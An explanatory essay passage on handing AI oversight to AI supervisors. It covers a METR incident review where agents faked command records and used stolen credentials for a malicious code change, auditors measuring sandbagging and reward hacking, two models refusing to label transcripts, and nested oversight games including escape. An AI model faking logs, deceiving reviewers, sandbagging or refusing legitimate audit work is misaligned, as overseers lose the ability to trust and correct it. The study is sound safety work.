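- They drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for who wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for 6 more.
- OpenAI repeated an earlier version of this search on a larger sample.
- OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, which the investigators compared with their own estimates.

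These checks worked best for questions with definite answers. The estimated times were mostly within a few minutes of the true ones. The tracing checks also revealed a weakness in the AI search, which had traced only 3 of 15 messages about the attack to their authors in an earlier, smaller set of transcripts. A closer search by OpenAI traced 6.

Other mistakes went unnoticed for some time. One AI reviewer left out a lot of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A first search for deception missed that agents had faked the record of some of their commands. A later search found faked records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed some cases.

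The AI reviewers also tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewer's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reviewer, it suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they couldn't rule out that it had, and they doubted they would have noticed.

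METR called the AI reviewers "often-unreliable" and thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their errors. But the investigators had so much material that they had to rely on AI verdicts before they had the evidence to justify a handoff, and other investigators of large incidents will probably face the same problem.

Hall and Thompson (2026) responded in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* by testing newer AI auditors on METR's labelled dataset. While wrongly flagging 5% of harmless transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts when given METR's original instructions.

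Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. The first conclusion holds only if the behaviour is fairly common. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of sandbagging and has a false-alarm rate of 5.1%, but the developer believes that rate is 5%. If 10% of transcripts contain sandbagging, the formula that corrects for the auditor's errors gives an estimate of 10.1%. If only 0.1% do, it gives 0.23%, more than twice the true figure.

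### When each model vouches for the next

A handoff may happen more than once. People check the first supervisor, which labels the data for a second, which labels the data for a third. If 2% of labels go wrong at each step and later models inherit every error, the share of wrong labels after five steps is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

Someone who compared each model only with its predecessor would find about 98% agreement every time. Detecting the growing error requires comparing the models with human labels or another independent standard.

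Errors don't have to accumulate this way. If each new model also corrected half of the errors it inherited, the error rate would be under 4% after five steps and would stay there. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* relies on a similar hope that the first trusted AIs, if they are good enough, may make their successors more trustworthy, and that those successors may do the same. The post estimates a more than 90% chance of this working after a good start and with about a month's lead over outside dangers, but that estimate is a judgment, not based on measurements. The post also mostly sets aside the possibilities that the first AIs are scheming or behave differently when they recognise a test.

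Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate when such a chain would work. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues treat each step as a game between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it, and use chess-style Elo ratings to predict the result:

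chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

Nested oversight succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more opportunities to fail. Suppose skill as an overseer and skill as an opponent rise equally with general ability, and the final model is 1,000 points above the first overseer in general ability. If an overseer has an 800-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, oversight succeeds 24% of the time with one step and 86% with five. If the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, one step is best and the chance of success is low. Nested oversight therefore works only if detecting bad behaviour is easier than hiding it.

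Engels and colleagues estimated these ratings from four games between language models. Even with the best number of steps, their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability were poor:

| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the liar in a party game | 13.5% |
| Detecting a hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated escape | 9.4% |

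The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The games were simple, and the researchers had told the models to deceive. The researchers also estimated each step separately, but in a real chain one deceived overseer could weaken all the later ones.

### Should human sampling ever end?

The best argument for sampling permanently is that it takes little human effort and detects problems that AI supervisors share. A few thousand audits give the same bound however many verdicts the supervisor produces, and the bound holds even if the judges' errors aren't independent. Sampling can also catch gradual changes that a one-off test would miss. Kim proposes using AI judges to supplement human ratings, not replace them, and collecting more of the human ratings on the types of case where AI ratings predict them poorly.

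The argument against continued checking is that human labels may stop being informative. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 0.5% of cases and human auditors are wrong on 3%, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 3.5% of cases, and the human will be wrong in about 86% of those disagreements, so correcting the supervisor to match the human would make it worse. If auditors recognise only 1% of the supervisor's errors, bounding its error rate at 0.1% takes 300,000 audits in which they find no errors.

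People also seem to be losing track of the work already. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work. Under Anthropic's definition, a human supervises this work and approves the results, but doesn't have to understand them. Redwood Research expects that human labour could quickly become uncompetitive once AIs are good enough to trust with this work.

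These arguments apply to different kinds of cases. People can still check whether a command deleted the wrong files, so there is little reason to stop sampling verdicts on such commands. For a long research argument, they may be able to check only single steps, or whether an experiment gives the same result when repeated. A developer can measure how useful the human checks still are by adding canaries, the planted errors from the previous section, to the audit sample. If auditors stop finding them, a clean audit no longer provides evidence that the supervisor is right.
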